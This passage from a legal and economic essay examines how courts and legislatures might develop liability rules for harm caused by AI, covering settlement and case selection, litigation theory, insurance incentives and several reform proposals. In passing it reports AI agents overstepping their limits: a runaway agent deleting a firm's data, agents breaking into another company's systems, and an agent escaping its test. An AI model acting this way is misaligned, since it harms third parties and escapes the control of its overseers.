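If the developer of the runaway agent pays the delivery company £300,000 to drop its claim, no judge will decide whether deleting a firm's data counts as damaging its property, and the next company to lose its data will face the same uncertainty. Courts make rules only from disputes that reach them and end in a reasoned decision, so the argument from Mansfield depends partly on which AI disputes do both. Some economists have argued that this selection improves the law, because bad rules lead to more lawsuits than good ones.

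### How claims drop out before judgment

Negligence law compensates people for harm, not for risk. If a delivery robot swerves towards a child and stops an inch short, nobody has a claim, even if the fault is the same one that broke the pedestrian's hip. Most small losses don't reach court either. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the damages, often about a third, and a third of a $3,000 claim does not pay for an expert to examine the robot's software. A class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many, can make small claims worth bringing if they are alike. It suits a million customers who each lost $2 to the same false advertisement better than a thousand pedestrians who fell in different ways. If fake news stories mislead voters, a court may be unable to measure any individual's loss.

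A seriously injured person still has to prove who caused the injury, which is especially hard when the harm takes years to appear. Lior suggests market-share liability for such cases. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, so a company with 20 per cent of sales would owe $20,000 of a $100,000 loss. Lior thinks the doctrine suits AI because a few large companies sell similar systems, but she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it to anything except DES. They have asked whether the products are interchangeable, which may be hard to show for chatbots because two of them rarely give identical answers.

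The law provides no claim for some harms that are easy enough to prove. Under *Washington v Davis* (1976), anyone who accuses an American government body of denying them equal protection has to prove that it meant to discriminate. That is very difficult if a biased pattern emerged from a system's training data without anyone intending it. *Visible to the Court* goes too far in extending this point to federal employment law, because employees can also challenge some practices for their discriminatory effects alone.

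An arbitration clause can keep a valid claim out of court. The parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide their disputes, and the arbitrator's award sets no precedent. Many American clauses also rule out class actions. Such a clause ordinarily binds only people who agreed to it, but a large company has so many customers that the people it injures are more likely to have done so. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple injured in an Uber ride to arbitration because someone ordering food on the wife's account had accepted the company's updated terms. A pedestrian who had once used the grocer's app might face the same argument.

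Section 230 blocks some claims against online services regardless of the evidence. In *Force v Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives alleged that Facebook's algorithms had recommended Hamas's content to people likely to act on it. A federal appeals court held that the statute barred the claims, so it never considered whether the recommendations had contributed to the attacks. In 2024 another appeals court read the statute more narrowly and held that it did not protect TikTok's own recommendations to a child. Chatbot developers probably have a weaker defence than Facebook had, because the statute covers information provided by someone else, and a chatbot generates its own text.

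Defendants settle many of the claims that remain, as they did in *Garcia*. A defendant's bankruptcy can interrupt a lawsuit, but a defendant's lack of money more often prevents one from starting. A lawyer who sees that a start-up has few assets and no insurance is unlikely to spend $100,000 proving that it was careless.

Suppose robots hurt 1,000 pedestrians in one state in a year. Perhaps 800 have injuries too small to be worth a lawsuit, 60 cannot prove why the robot hit them, ten have to arbitrate and 120 settle. The other ten cases reach judgment, and one or two of those might go to an appeal court. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic numbers, appeal judges would have to make a rule for all the accidents from a tiny, unrepresentative sample.

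### What has reached the federal courts

*Visible to the Court* provides the best available count of AI disputes in American courts. Julie Yu and three colleagues searched a government repository of federal opinions in April 2026 and found 727 that used the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. One researcher read all 727 and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, which left 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026.

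The team developed its categories by reading five batches of ten opinions together, then had the language model GPT-5 classify the rest. To check the results, two people classified 50 opinions by hand. Agreement on the topic was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Topic | Opinions | Example of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI used in legal proceedings | 217 | A litigant submits a document that AI wrote |
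| Intellectual property | 135 | Authors sue Meta for training a model on their books |
| Consumer protection | 86 | A company exaggerates what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | An app stores users' facial measurements without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | Plaintiffs say a railway relied on automated track checks instead of fences |
| Justice and equity | 22 | Job applicants accuse recruitment software of bias |
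| Anti-competition | 18 | Plaintiffs accuse Meta of using AI to build a monopoly |

In most of the 217 opinions in the largest group, a judge was dealing with a lawyer or litigant who had used AI to write court documents. None of that group concerns who pays for harm from AI. The 38 opinions on harmful conduct are the closest to the robot case, but they include a software firm's complaint that another company had used its AI service without paying. In 27 of the 38, somebody affected by an AI system was suing its owner or user. One plaintiff alleged that Uber's model had marked her ride as high risk for sexual assault, and that Uber neither changed the driver nor warned her.

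Readers quoting the percentages need to know which total each one uses. Harmful conduct makes up 7 per cent of all 559 opinions and 8 per cent of the 469 opinions in the paper's summary table. It would make up 11 per cent of the 342 opinions outside the legal-proceedings group. The table also puts that group at 27 per cent, which would fit 127 opinions rather than 217.

Yu's team compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for about 15 per cent of incidents but only 5 per cent of opinions. Intellectual property accounted for 29 per cent of opinions, while the nearest category of incident had two entries out of nearly 1,000. The category for failures and limitations of AI systems had 261 incidents, or 26 per cent, and no clear counterpart among the opinions.

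Some of those 261 failures may have led to lawsuits that the team counted under another category. The incident database sorts events by what went wrong with the technology, whereas the team sorted opinions by legal claim. A crash caused by faulty software would be a system failure in the database and harmful conduct in court. One person matched the two sets of categories by reading their descriptions, and nobody traced individual incidents to see whether they led to lawsuits. The comparison is therefore better evidence about discrimination, where the categories are similar, than about accidents.

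More seriously, the study leaves out state courts, where people file most American tort claims. *Raine* and *Walters* are both state cases. The search would also have missed federal opinions that discussed an "algorithm" or "Autopilot" without mentioning artificial intelligence early on. So there are probably well over 38 rulings on injuries from AI, though nobody seems to have counted them.

The 38 federal opinions come from two decades and many courts. Even several times that number would be few compared with the hundreds of similar promissory-note cases that came before Mansfield. The opinions also differ widely in subject, and a dispute about railway fences does little to prepare a judge for one about chatbots. But the number of AI-related opinions has more than doubled since 2023, so this may change quickly.

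### Why lawsuits might remove bad rules

The theory that litigation improves the law dates mostly from the 1970s. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that judges tend to make common-law rules efficient, meaning roughly that the rules keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the law professor George Priest separately proposed explanations that do not depend on what judges want.

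Rubin's model in *Judge Made Law* (1998) starts from the fact that most disputes settle, so only the rest can change the law. Suppose grocers are not liable for kerb injuries, and a grocer runs 100 robots in a city where one health insurer covers everybody. As in the earlier example, a better sensor would cost £300 a year per robot and prevent £1,000 of injuries. Over ten years, a rule that made grocers liable would save the insurer £1 million and cost the grocer £300,000 in sensors.

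The insurer has just paid £20,000 for one broken hip, and it thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of persuading a court to change the rule. A trial would cost each side £30,000. The lawsuit is worth £72,000 to the insurer, which is 10 per cent of £1,020,000, minus its costs. The grocer expects to lose £62,000, which is 10 per cent of £320,000, plus its costs. They go to trial because the insurer would settle for no less than £72,000 and the grocer would pay no more than £62,000. The insurer will probably lose, but it has the same reason to try again after the next accident. At those odds, a court is more likely than not to change the rule within seven trials.

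If grocers are already liable, the incentives are reversed, because a trial carries a 10 per cent chance of overturning the good rule. The insurer would accept almost any offer rather than risk £1 million, and the grocer would pay up to £18,000 to avoid the trial. They settle, and the good rule stays in place because nobody challenges it.

In Priest's version, bad rules lead to larger losses, and people are more willing to go to court over larger losses, so judges see bad rules more often. Judges would then replace more bad rules than good ones, even if they decided at random and the parties had no interest in future cases.

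Suppose each of 50 states has either a good rule or a bad one. The bad rule produces eight trials a year in a state and the good rule two, and every trial has the same small chance of switching the state's rule. The split settles at 40 states with the good rule and ten with the bad one, because each group then produces 80 trials a year. *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* (Miceli 2008) finds the same kind of balance in a formal model. Litigation pushes most states towards one rule but normally leaves some with the other. Stronger respect for precedent slows changes in both directions without altering the final split.

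Zywicki objects that Rubin and Priest explain only why litigants demand new rules, and examines when courts supply them. That supply depends partly on judges' preferences. Miceli's formula implies that if four-fifths of judges in the 50 states preferred the bad rule, only half the states would end up with the good one.

### Settlements and unequal stakes

The numbers above are based on the assumption that the bad rule produces more trials, but it may produce more accidents without producing more trials. When victims expect to lose in court, they accept low offers or give up. Suppose the bad rule causes 100 accidents a year in each state, of which 2 per cent go to trial, and the good rule causes 40, of which 10 per cent do. Judges then hear four cases a year under the good rule and two under the bad one, so by the same arithmetic only a third of states end up with the good rule. Miceli adds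 that lawsuits are themselves a cost, so a rule that encourages many of them is worse than it looks from its accident record alone.

Rubin's model has a different weakness. It works only if both sides care about future cases, and the pedestrian does not. Suppose that she has a £100,000 claim and an even chance of persuading a court to make grocers liable, and that a trial again costs each side £30,000. The lawsuit is worth £20,000 to her. The grocer expects to lose £230,000, because a ruling against it would mean paying for ten years of sensors as well as compensating her. It can offer her the full £100,000, and she would be much better off accepting than going to trial.

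That settlement is fine for her, but it leaves the rule untested. If the grocer pays generously whenever a victim has good evidence, and goes to trial only when someone ran in front of a robot, most reported decisions will favour grocers. The economist Jack Hirshleifer generalised the point in 1982. As Rubin summarises him, the law could come to favour whichever side can more easily organise and pay for litigation, whether or not its preferred rule is efficient.

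Victims can overcome part of this disadvantage by sharing lawyers. A firm that represents hundreds of people has an interest in future cases, and Rubin and a co-author concluded in 1994 that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern American tort law. The coordinated suits against OpenAI give their lawyers some of the same opportunity to shape the law. But lawyers gain from rules that produce well-paid claims, and those rules do not always prevent the most injuries.

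A failed challenge can also strengthen a bad rule because, as William Landes and Posner pointed out in 1979, it adds another precedent against the challenger. The insurer's 10 per cent chance might fall to 5 per cent the next time. Existing rules also determine which accidents judges see, a problem Gillian Hadfield raised in 1992. If the law required an employee to watch every robot, courts would hear about very few unwatched robots and would have little evidence that they had become safe.

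Rubin conceded in 1998 that models like his "have not succeeded in the original task" of explaining why the common law is efficient. These models fit Mansfield's insurance cases better than they fit most others, because merchants and underwriters expected to deal with each other again, so they had some reason to contest a rule that cost the trade more than it saved. AI companies and their large business customers are in a similar position. An injured pedestrian is not, unless an insurer or law firm with an interest in later cases takes up hers.

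### The economic loss rule, 1970–2005

Whether courts gradually agree on better rules is partly a factual question. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) studied it in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, testing a theory that Posner, by then a federal judge, had helped to start. They looked at the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from suing in tort when they have lost only money. If a builder fits windows badly, the owner can sue in tort over furniture ruined by rain, but has to rely on a contract to recover the cost of refitting the windows. A similar rule would hinder the delivery company's claim if it sued in America.

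One study covered 461 state appellate decisions on construction disputes. Building methods and the industry's economics changed little between 1970 and 2005, so there was no obvious reason for the best rule to vary by year or state. Courts applied the economic loss rule in 63 per cent of the decisions. In 25 per cent they made an exception that most states accept, such as one for fraud, and in the remaining 12 per cent they made one that courts elsewhere had rejected.

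For about 25 years those unusual exceptions became rarer. Niblett and colleagues write that if they had done the study a decade earlier, they would have reported that the law had converged. After the mid-1990s the exceptions became more common again, even where the parties had a written contract. States also diverged. New York courts made exceptions of either kind in 16 per cent of cases and California courts in 53 per cent. Colorado let property owners sue builders in tort, but neighbouring Utah did not. The states' economies, their methods of choosing judges and the judges' politics did not explain the differences.

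Appeals are a small and unrepresentative share of disputes, so the selection of cases may have produced this pattern. Niblett and colleagues reply that they recorded the rule each court applied, not how often plaintiffs won. An unusual set of cases should not change what a court says the law is, though it can easily distort a success rate.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging for courts. Judges used fewer unusual exceptions in states with more of these cases, and fewer after a state's first ten decisions than during them. Across the whole period, courts applied either the rule or a widely accepted exception 88 per cent of the time, which is probably predictable enough for an insurer. A single state can also have a settled rule even when courts across the country disagree.

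The study is harder to reconcile with the idea that litigation steadily improves the law. Judges had 35 years, hundreds of appeals and a stable industry, yet they moved towards a common rule and then away from it. Judges deciding robot cases will have fewer appeals to learn from, and the robots will change between appeals.

### Disasters that come before any case law

Courts need a series of disputes to develop law case by case. If someone uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon, or an agent disables the power grid across several countries, the first judgment will come after most of the harm has been done. Judges will not have had much practice from near misses either.

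Less dramatic harms can also spread faster than courts can rule on them. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive AI capability would cost about a tenth as much a year later. At that rate, a method of fraud that cost £100,000 when the first victim sued would cost £100 by the time an appeal court ruled three years later, and far more people could afford to use it.

The usual reply is that the prospect of liability can influence companies before any court rules. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage, and expects to pay for all of it. Its expected liability is £10 million a year. A safeguard that costs £3 million a year and halves the risk would save it £5 million, so it should buy the safeguard even if no court has ever ruled on such a disaster. Fear of liability did influence America's early reactor makers.

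Insurers can strengthen this incentive. Lior argues that they can encourage policyholders to use AI carefully and help them prevent losses while courts are still working out the best approach. An insurer that had never seen a catastrophe could still charge a developer less for testing its agents on a properly isolated network.

However, this calculation assumes that the developer expects to be liable. If it thinks there is only an even chance that a court would make it pay, its expected liability falls to £5 million, and the safeguard saves it £2.5 million, less than its £3 million cost. Uncertain law can therefore weaken precautions before any accident has happened.

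The calculation also assumes that the developer could pay £10 billion. If its assets are worth £1 billion, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected liability is then at most £1 million a year, and halving the risk saves it only £500,000. Even if a court announced in advance that developers must pay for all the harm they cause, the safeguard would still be a bad investment for this company. A much richer company would have more reason to buy it.

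Insurance does not remove this limit, because insurers cap what they will pay, as they did for early nuclear reactors. AI may be harder to insure in one respect, since a single faulty update could cause accidents for thousands of customers on the same day. An insurer that sells the developer £200 million of cover has good reason to help prevent a £200 million accident. But it would pay no more for a £10 billion disaster, so it gains nothing from a safeguard that only makes the worst disasters smaller.

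## Who should make the rule: courts, legislatures or both

A developer with £1 billion in assets cannot pay for a £10 billion disaster, whether a court or a legislature made it liable. But a legislature can require insurance or set up a compensation fund, which judges generally cannot do. The case for relying on courts is therefore better for ordinary accidents and errors than for catastrophes, though scholars disagree about how much judges should do on their own even in ordinary cases.

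### Leaving it to the courts

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that people who call for new AI liability laws mostly want protection they already have, because tort law covers careless harm whatever tool was used. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson argues that a chatbot's false accusation raises similar questions: whether the company designed the chatbot carelessly, and whether it kept publishing the statement after learning it was false.

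He accepts that AI can make fault hard to prove, but thinks judges can respond by leaving the loss with the victim, imposing strict liability, or presuming carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. In 2013 a federal judge let claims over suddenly accelerating Toyotas continue even though the plaintiff's expert could not say for certain which software bug was responsible. The same approach would help the pedestrian, who cannot say why the robot swerved.

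Dickinson also mentions a test that the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2025. Under it, an AI system would be reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and machines doing the same task. Suppose human couriers make 80 per cent of a city's deliveries and injure ten pedestrians per million deliveries, while robots make the rest and injure five. The average is nine, so a robot model that injures seven would pass. Once robots make 80 per cent of the deliveries, the average falls to six and the same model would fail. The test would become stricter without any new ruling, unlike a rule that an employee must watch every robot. It is less suited to judging a single accident, because a model with a good record can still have an obvious fault that its developer ignored.

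Dickinson bases his warning about early statutes on the history of the lift. American judges applied ordinary negligence law to lifts, while legislators wrote detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that went faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, a rule that probably pleased the lift operators' union. He expects AI statutes to turn out similarly, because legislators who know little about the technology will ask the largest companies for advice, and those companies will recommend rules they can afford to follow. When Mississippi required social media companies to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky left the state.

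In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Cuéllar (2019), then a justice of California's Supreme Court, describes the common law as a backstop that already regulates AI where no more specific rule exists. Judges faced related questions decades earlier. In 1982, for example, an Arizona court had to consider punitive damages against a haulage company that had not used information technology to stop its drivers working excessive hours. Legislators can add to a backstop whenever they like, so Cuéllar's argument leaves them more room than Dickinson's does.

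One of Dickinson's footnotes contains a good objection to his argument. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a claim against a lift manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. The general law did cover lifts, but it gave that claimant no compensation from the manufacturer. New York's courts did not abandon the same rule for cars until *MacPherson* in 1916. Dickinson could reply that the legislatures of the time were no more helpful, since their lift statutes mostly dealt with ropes, brakes and attendants.

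Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law needs three changes before AI companies are held accountable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 article, Weil suggested charging developers punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been disasters. If about 100 such accidents happen for every £10 billion disaster, adding £100 million to the damages for each would make developers pay for the disaster in advance, while they still have the money. Judges created punitive damages and could in principle extend them to these accidents. But courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so this would be a much bigger change than applying existing rules to a new technology.

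Another objection is that lawsuits can discourage companies from finding out what went wrong. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), Michael Celone and five co-authors argue that a thorough investigation of an AI incident gives plaintiffs evidence of fault, so firms write down less than safety engineers need. This problem arises under any liability rule, including one in a statute, but legislatures are better placed to fix it. Congress, for example, has barred litigants in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence. Judges have mostly been reluctant to create a similar protection for companies' internal reviews.

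### A statute for death and injury

Soyer and Tettenborn concluded that leaving English law to adapt by itself would be unfair to some victims. Suppose a mining company's safety officer carelessly misses a gas leak and a miner is hurt. The company has to pay, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. If a computer system misses the same leak, the miner has no negligence claim unless some person was careless in choosing, programming or supervising it. Soyer and Tettenborn see no good reason why the miner's compensation should depend on whether a human or a machine made the mistake.

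They want Parliament to divide claims according to what the victim has lost. For death and personal injury, businesses that use or supply AI would be strictly liable if the AI was defective. It would be defective if it failed to do the job people could reasonably expect of it and the failure made damage more likely. Defects would include faults that a system acquired by learning after its release. The pedestrian could claim from the grocer, the developer or both, without having to show that either was careless.

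For harm to reputation, privacy or dignity, they propose a special rule based on fault. The business responsible for a machine would be liable if a person who made the same decision would have been negligent. It would not matter how the machine reached its decision or whether the business had good reason to trust the machine. An editor who printed an unchecked accusation of embezzlement would probably be negligent, so Mark Walters would have had a better argument on negligence against OpenAI under this rule, though he would still have had no loss to show.

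The weak point of the scheme is a defence that Soyer and Tettenborn borrow from product liability, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the technology of the time. AI developers will often be able to say that nobody could have predicted a particular failure. But English judges have read the defence narrowly. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions before any test could show which bags of blood carried the virus. The judge held that the defence was unavailable because suppliers knew that some bags were infected. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its robots sometimes misread kerbs could not use the defence just because it couldn't predict which kerb they would misread.

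Geistfeld's worry about paying twice for insurance applies here too. Soyer and Tettenborn's partial answer is that injured people are much less likely to be insured than the owners of damaged property.

They propose no new regime for property damage or financial loss, arguing that AI does not add enough risk to justify one. That view was reasonable when they published the article in February 2023, but it is harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Dickinson expects this kind of assumption to go out of date once a legislature has enacted it. Enacting this one would have done little harm, because the scheme leaves those losses to the common law, which judges would have remained free to extend.

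### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), are more optimistic about tort law. They think scholars have exaggerated the difficulty that opaque systems pose, because many tort rules do not depend on anyone's state of mind. A judge can find a robot's design defective by comparing it with a safer design, without knowing how the software reached its decision.

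Abraham and Sharkey are more concerned that courts will look for a single rule. Over several centuries, tort law has moved from many specialised rules towards one general standard of care. They think AI needs specialised rules instead, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation applying to different uses and harms. They expect that treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service, or giving all of it immunity like that of section 230 will be unworkable more often than not.

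This approach could be awkward for a company whose model has many uses. The same model might steer a delivery robot, help an accountant prepare tax returns and talk to a lonely teenager. If each use had its own rule, the developer would need to know all of them, and the parties in borderline cases would first have to argue about which one applied. Courts would also need more cases to settle several rules than to settle one. Abraham and Sharkey themselves say the critical question is whether tort law can handle this much variety.

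Businesses and insurers already work with different liability rules for different risks. A lorry driver is liable for negligence, the lorry's manufacturer is liable for defects, and in many American states a company that transports explosives is strictly liable if they go off. Insurers sell separate policies for such risks. If AI liability rules were also specialised, a grocer, at least, would have to learn only the rule for robots. Mansfield's record also gives some support to specialised rules, since he announced good faith as a principle for all contracts but his duty of disclosure lasted mainly in insurance.

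### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball likes case-by-case law for most purposes because it responds to harms that have happened, while politicians often legislate against harms they have imagined. He makes an exception for the development of the most advanced models. If nothing changes, he expects the first real standards to come from "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic", in whichever case comes first. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved. When the Chinese start-up Monica AI released an agent called Manus that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic was the easiest company for anyone harmed by the agent to sue, however small Anthropic's part in the harm.

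Ball's deeper objection concerns foreseeability. He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and starts selling it. Almost any crime or accident the customers later cause is foreseeable in a general way, but no seller could pay for everything people do with intelligence. American law does not make telephone companies pay for frauds that people commit by phone, and he thinks model developers should have similar protection.

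Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims for harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would still be liable for their own accidents, so the developer whose agent escaped from its test would get no protection. Ball suggests that legislators could weaken the immunity by limiting it to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in damage, or by replacing it with a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut.

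If the scheme had been in force and OpenAI had been certified before the shooting at Florida State University, the company could have argued that the gunman misused ChatGPT, and ordinary carelessness on its part would not have been enough to make it liable. A reader of Hyperdimensional raised the main difficulty when Ball suggested relying more on contracts, and it applies here too. Bystanders have not agreed to anything, and leaving them with the loss is also a policy choice, one that spares the developer, which could have done far more to prevent it.

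Ball can reply that certified developers would prevent more harm, and that victims could still sue the person who misused the model. But a gunman rarely has much money. Ball points out that about half of what American defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Congress funds that programme with a small tax on each dose. His proposal for AI has no equivalent programme, and adding one would make the exchange much fairer to people like the Florida victims.

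Developers might also choose the most lenient auditor. To discourage this, Ball would have the commission cancel the licence of a negligent auditor, which would end the protection of every developer that auditor had certified. This is a strong deterrent, but the commission might well be reluctant to use it if most of the industry had chosen the same auditor, because cancelling the licence would expose all of those companies to lawsuits at once.

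Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would have engineers set the standards instead of auditors. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and their profession would write technical and ethical standards for each field and discipline its own members. This would create something like the informed merchant community Mansfield relied on, and give AI engineers more independence from their employers than they have now. American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their profession, and could judge engineers the same way. But doctors mostly put their own patients at risk, while a self-driving car can injure pedestrians, who are not the engineers' clients. Courts would therefore still need to check whether the engineers' standards protected such people.

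### Bentham's dog

All these proposals leave some rules to judges, and Jeremy Bentham objected on principle to judges making law. In 1792 he wrote *Truth versus Ashhurst*, a reply to a speech praising English law by Sir William Ashhurst, who had sat beside Mansfield for 18 years. Bentham wrote that judges make law as a man makes it for his dog: "you wait till he does it, and then beat him for it."

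A grocer could make the same complaint if it ran its robots without employees watching them, as its competitors did, and no statute or precedent required a watcher. If a court decided after an accident that reasonable care required one, the grocer would have to pay for breaking a rule that nobody had announced.

The usual answer is that negligence law makes people pay only for harm they could have foreseen. The grocer knew that robots sometimes hit people, so it had reason to take precautions before any judge told it to. Ordinary damages are also meant to compensate the victim, whereas the man beats his dog to teach it. If the grocer does not pay for the broken hip, the pedestrian will, and she had even less warning than the grocer did.

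This answer only partly succeeds, because someone who can foresee an accident may still not foresee which precaution a court will demand. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* knew about storms, but could hardly have known that judges would expect a radio. The complaint is stronger still against punitive damages, because they are meant to punish.

Courts can soften the problem by applying a new rule mainly to later accidents. In *Molitor v Kaneland* (1959), the Supreme Court of Illinois abolished the immunity of school districts from negligence claims. It applied the change to the boy who had sued, but otherwise only to future injuries, because districts had relied on the old rule when deciding what insurance to buy. But a court that announces rules for the future looks even more like a legislature.

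Statutes can also catch people by surprise. In 1980 Congress made companies pay to clean up chemical waste they had dumped years earlier, in some cases legally. Vague statutes have a similar effect. From 1995 to 1998, Montana's daytime speed limit for cars was whatever was "reasonable and prudent". A man whom police had stopped at 85 miles an hour challenged the limit, and the state's highest court struck it down because drivers could not tell what speed was legal.

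Dickinson's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute from the 1980s that made it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer. Appeal courts disagreed for years over whether the statute covered people who were allowed to see information but used it for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it did not. A jury had already convicted the defendant, a police officer who had searched a number-plate database for private reasons.

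A legislature has one clear advantage over courts in that it can publish a precise rule and give everyone two years to prepare. Bentham's objection therefore supports clear statutes over judge-made law, but it gives little support to a statute that requires AI companies to be "reasonable" and leaves the rest to judges.

### Who chose the judges?

Strict liability makes everyone who orders groceries pay a little towards robot injuries, while negligence leaves more of the cost with the people the robots hit. Choosing between these rules means deciding how a society spreads a new risk, and many people think only elected representatives should do that. Hyperdimensional observes that America built its strict liability system largely "without any votes by legislatures or electorates".

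In most American states, voters elect their highest judges or decide whether to keep them, though probably few have tort law in mind. The objection has more force in England, where a commission selects judges. But a judge in either country has to decide the pedestrian's case. Dismissing her claim because the legislature has not acted would also allocate the risk, by leaving it with her.

The better reply is that legislatures can override judges' common-law rulings. Congress did so within nine months of *Stratton Oakmont*, and Parliament did so within three months of *Barker v Corus*. If a court makes AI developers strictly liable and voters dislike the result, their representatives can change the rule.

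However, legislators respond more to developers, who lobby, than to future accident victims, who do not. A legislature's decision to leave a ruling in place is therefore stronger evidence that it agrees when the court ruled against the industry than when it ruled against victims. The American law professor Einer Elhauge has argued that courts unsure how to read a statute should sometimes choose the reading that burdens the side better able to get it changed. By analogy, a judge who was undecided about the robot case might favour the pedestrian, since the industry could more easily get the legislature to change the rule. This is a useful way to break a tie, but a judge who relied on it often would be taking sides.

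Legislators sometimes take up victims' cause, particularly after a notorious incident. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties pressing for civil and criminal liability.

Legislatures also cannot override a ruling that rests on a constitution by passing an ordinary statute. If the US Supreme Court held that a chatbot's output is protected speech, Congress could not reverse that ruling this way. American judges who care about democratic choice therefore have a reason to decide AI cases on tort grounds when they can, and to leave the constitutional question for a case that cannot be decided without it.

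### Dividing the work

Courts and legislatures can share the task in several ways, and each would restore some of the conditions that helped Mansfield.

| Arrangement | Which of Mansfield's conditions it restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Statute after case law | Time for judges to develop rules before a legislature fixes them | A supply of similar cases |
| Non-binding restatement | One reasoned account of scattered decisions | Power to bind courts |
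| Specialist court | Judges who know the subject and see related cases | A voice for people outside the trade |
| Expert jury | Jurors who understand technical evidence | A voice for people outside the trade |
| Broad statute that courts fill in | Freedom to work from principles | A supply of similar cases |

Parliament codified marine insurance law in 1906, after judges had decided some 2,000 cases. Sir Mackenzie Chalmers, who drafted the act, thought that a codifying bill should at first reproduce the existing law, faults included, and leave improvements for later. This made bills easier to pass, but the improvements to insurance law did not come until 2015.

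AI law has far too few decisions to codify in this way, and the technology changes too fast for improvements that take a century. An expiry date would help reduce the delay. Congress originally set the Price–Anderson Act on nuclear accidents to expire after about ten years, which forced it to keep returning to the subject. An AI liability act that lapsed after five years would get a similar review, although companies would find it harder to plan beyond that date.

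**Restatements.** The American Law Institute's 1965 restatement of product liability law helped spread one state's rule across the country, and the Institute is now working on AI. Its Council approved a project in October 2024 to identify principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines", according to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Besides Geistfeld, the participants include Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale and James Anderson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A meeting of advisers and members to discuss a draft was scheduled for 26 June 2026, according to the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Council and the membership must both approve a text before it becomes the Institute's official position.

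The American Law Institute's AI project will produce "Principles", not a Restatement. The Institute writes Restatements mainly for judges, to set out existing common law. It generally writes Principles for legislatures, agencies and companies, but also addresses them to courts when a subject is so new that there is little law to restate. By choosing Principles, the Institute avoids implying that there is already much AI law to restate. It says that it may consider a more comprehensive approach later.

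A good set of principles would do some of what Mansfield did when he combined scattered rulings, and 50 state court systems need that more than his single court did. It would not produce new disputes, and no court would have to follow it. Critics also doubt the Institute's neutrality. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), which campaigns to limit liability, complains in *American Law Institute* that the Institute now promotes new kinds of liability under the name of restating the law. This is partly true, since very few states had adopted strict product liability when the Institute endorsed it. But in 1998 the Institute moved the law on design defects back towards negligence, so its changes do not always help plaintiffs.

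Legislatures can reject a restatement too. In 2018, soon after the Institute's members approved one on liability insurance, Ohio passed a law declaring that the document did not represent the state's public policy.

England created its Commercial Court in 1895 after merchants complained that ordinary judges did not understand their disputes. A similar court for AI would bring related cases before the same few judges, as the King's Bench did. This would be difficult in America because each state has its own tort law and no national court has final authority over all of it.

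Specialist judges can also help with case selection. Since 2015, English judges have been able to hear agreed test cases on questions that matter to financial markets, even if the parties have no live claim against each other. In June 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority used this procedure to ask whether common insurance policies covered businesses that had closed during the pandemic. Eight insurers took part, and the court examined 21 sample policy wordings. The Supreme Court gave the final ruling in January 2021, about seven months after the case began. A regulator could use the same procedure to ask whether deleting a company's data counts as damaging its property. The procedure would be less useful for deciding what reasonable care requires, which depends more on disputed facts.

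England's Admiralty judges have a good substitute for Mansfield's private conversations with people in the trade. In collision cases, experienced mariners sit beside the judge and advise on seamanship. Since a Court of Appeal decision in 2004, the parties have been able to see and answer that advice. Software engineers could advise the judge in the robot case on the same terms.

Expert juries are harder to justify. England abolished the last of its special juries in 1971, but Delaware still allows a judge to order one in a complex civil case. A jury of AI engineers would follow the evidence about the robot's software better than most juries. But the jurors would be judging whether people in their own trade had been careful enough, and the pedestrian would have good reason to object. Mansfield's merchant jurors usually avoided this problem because the people on both sides were merchants too.

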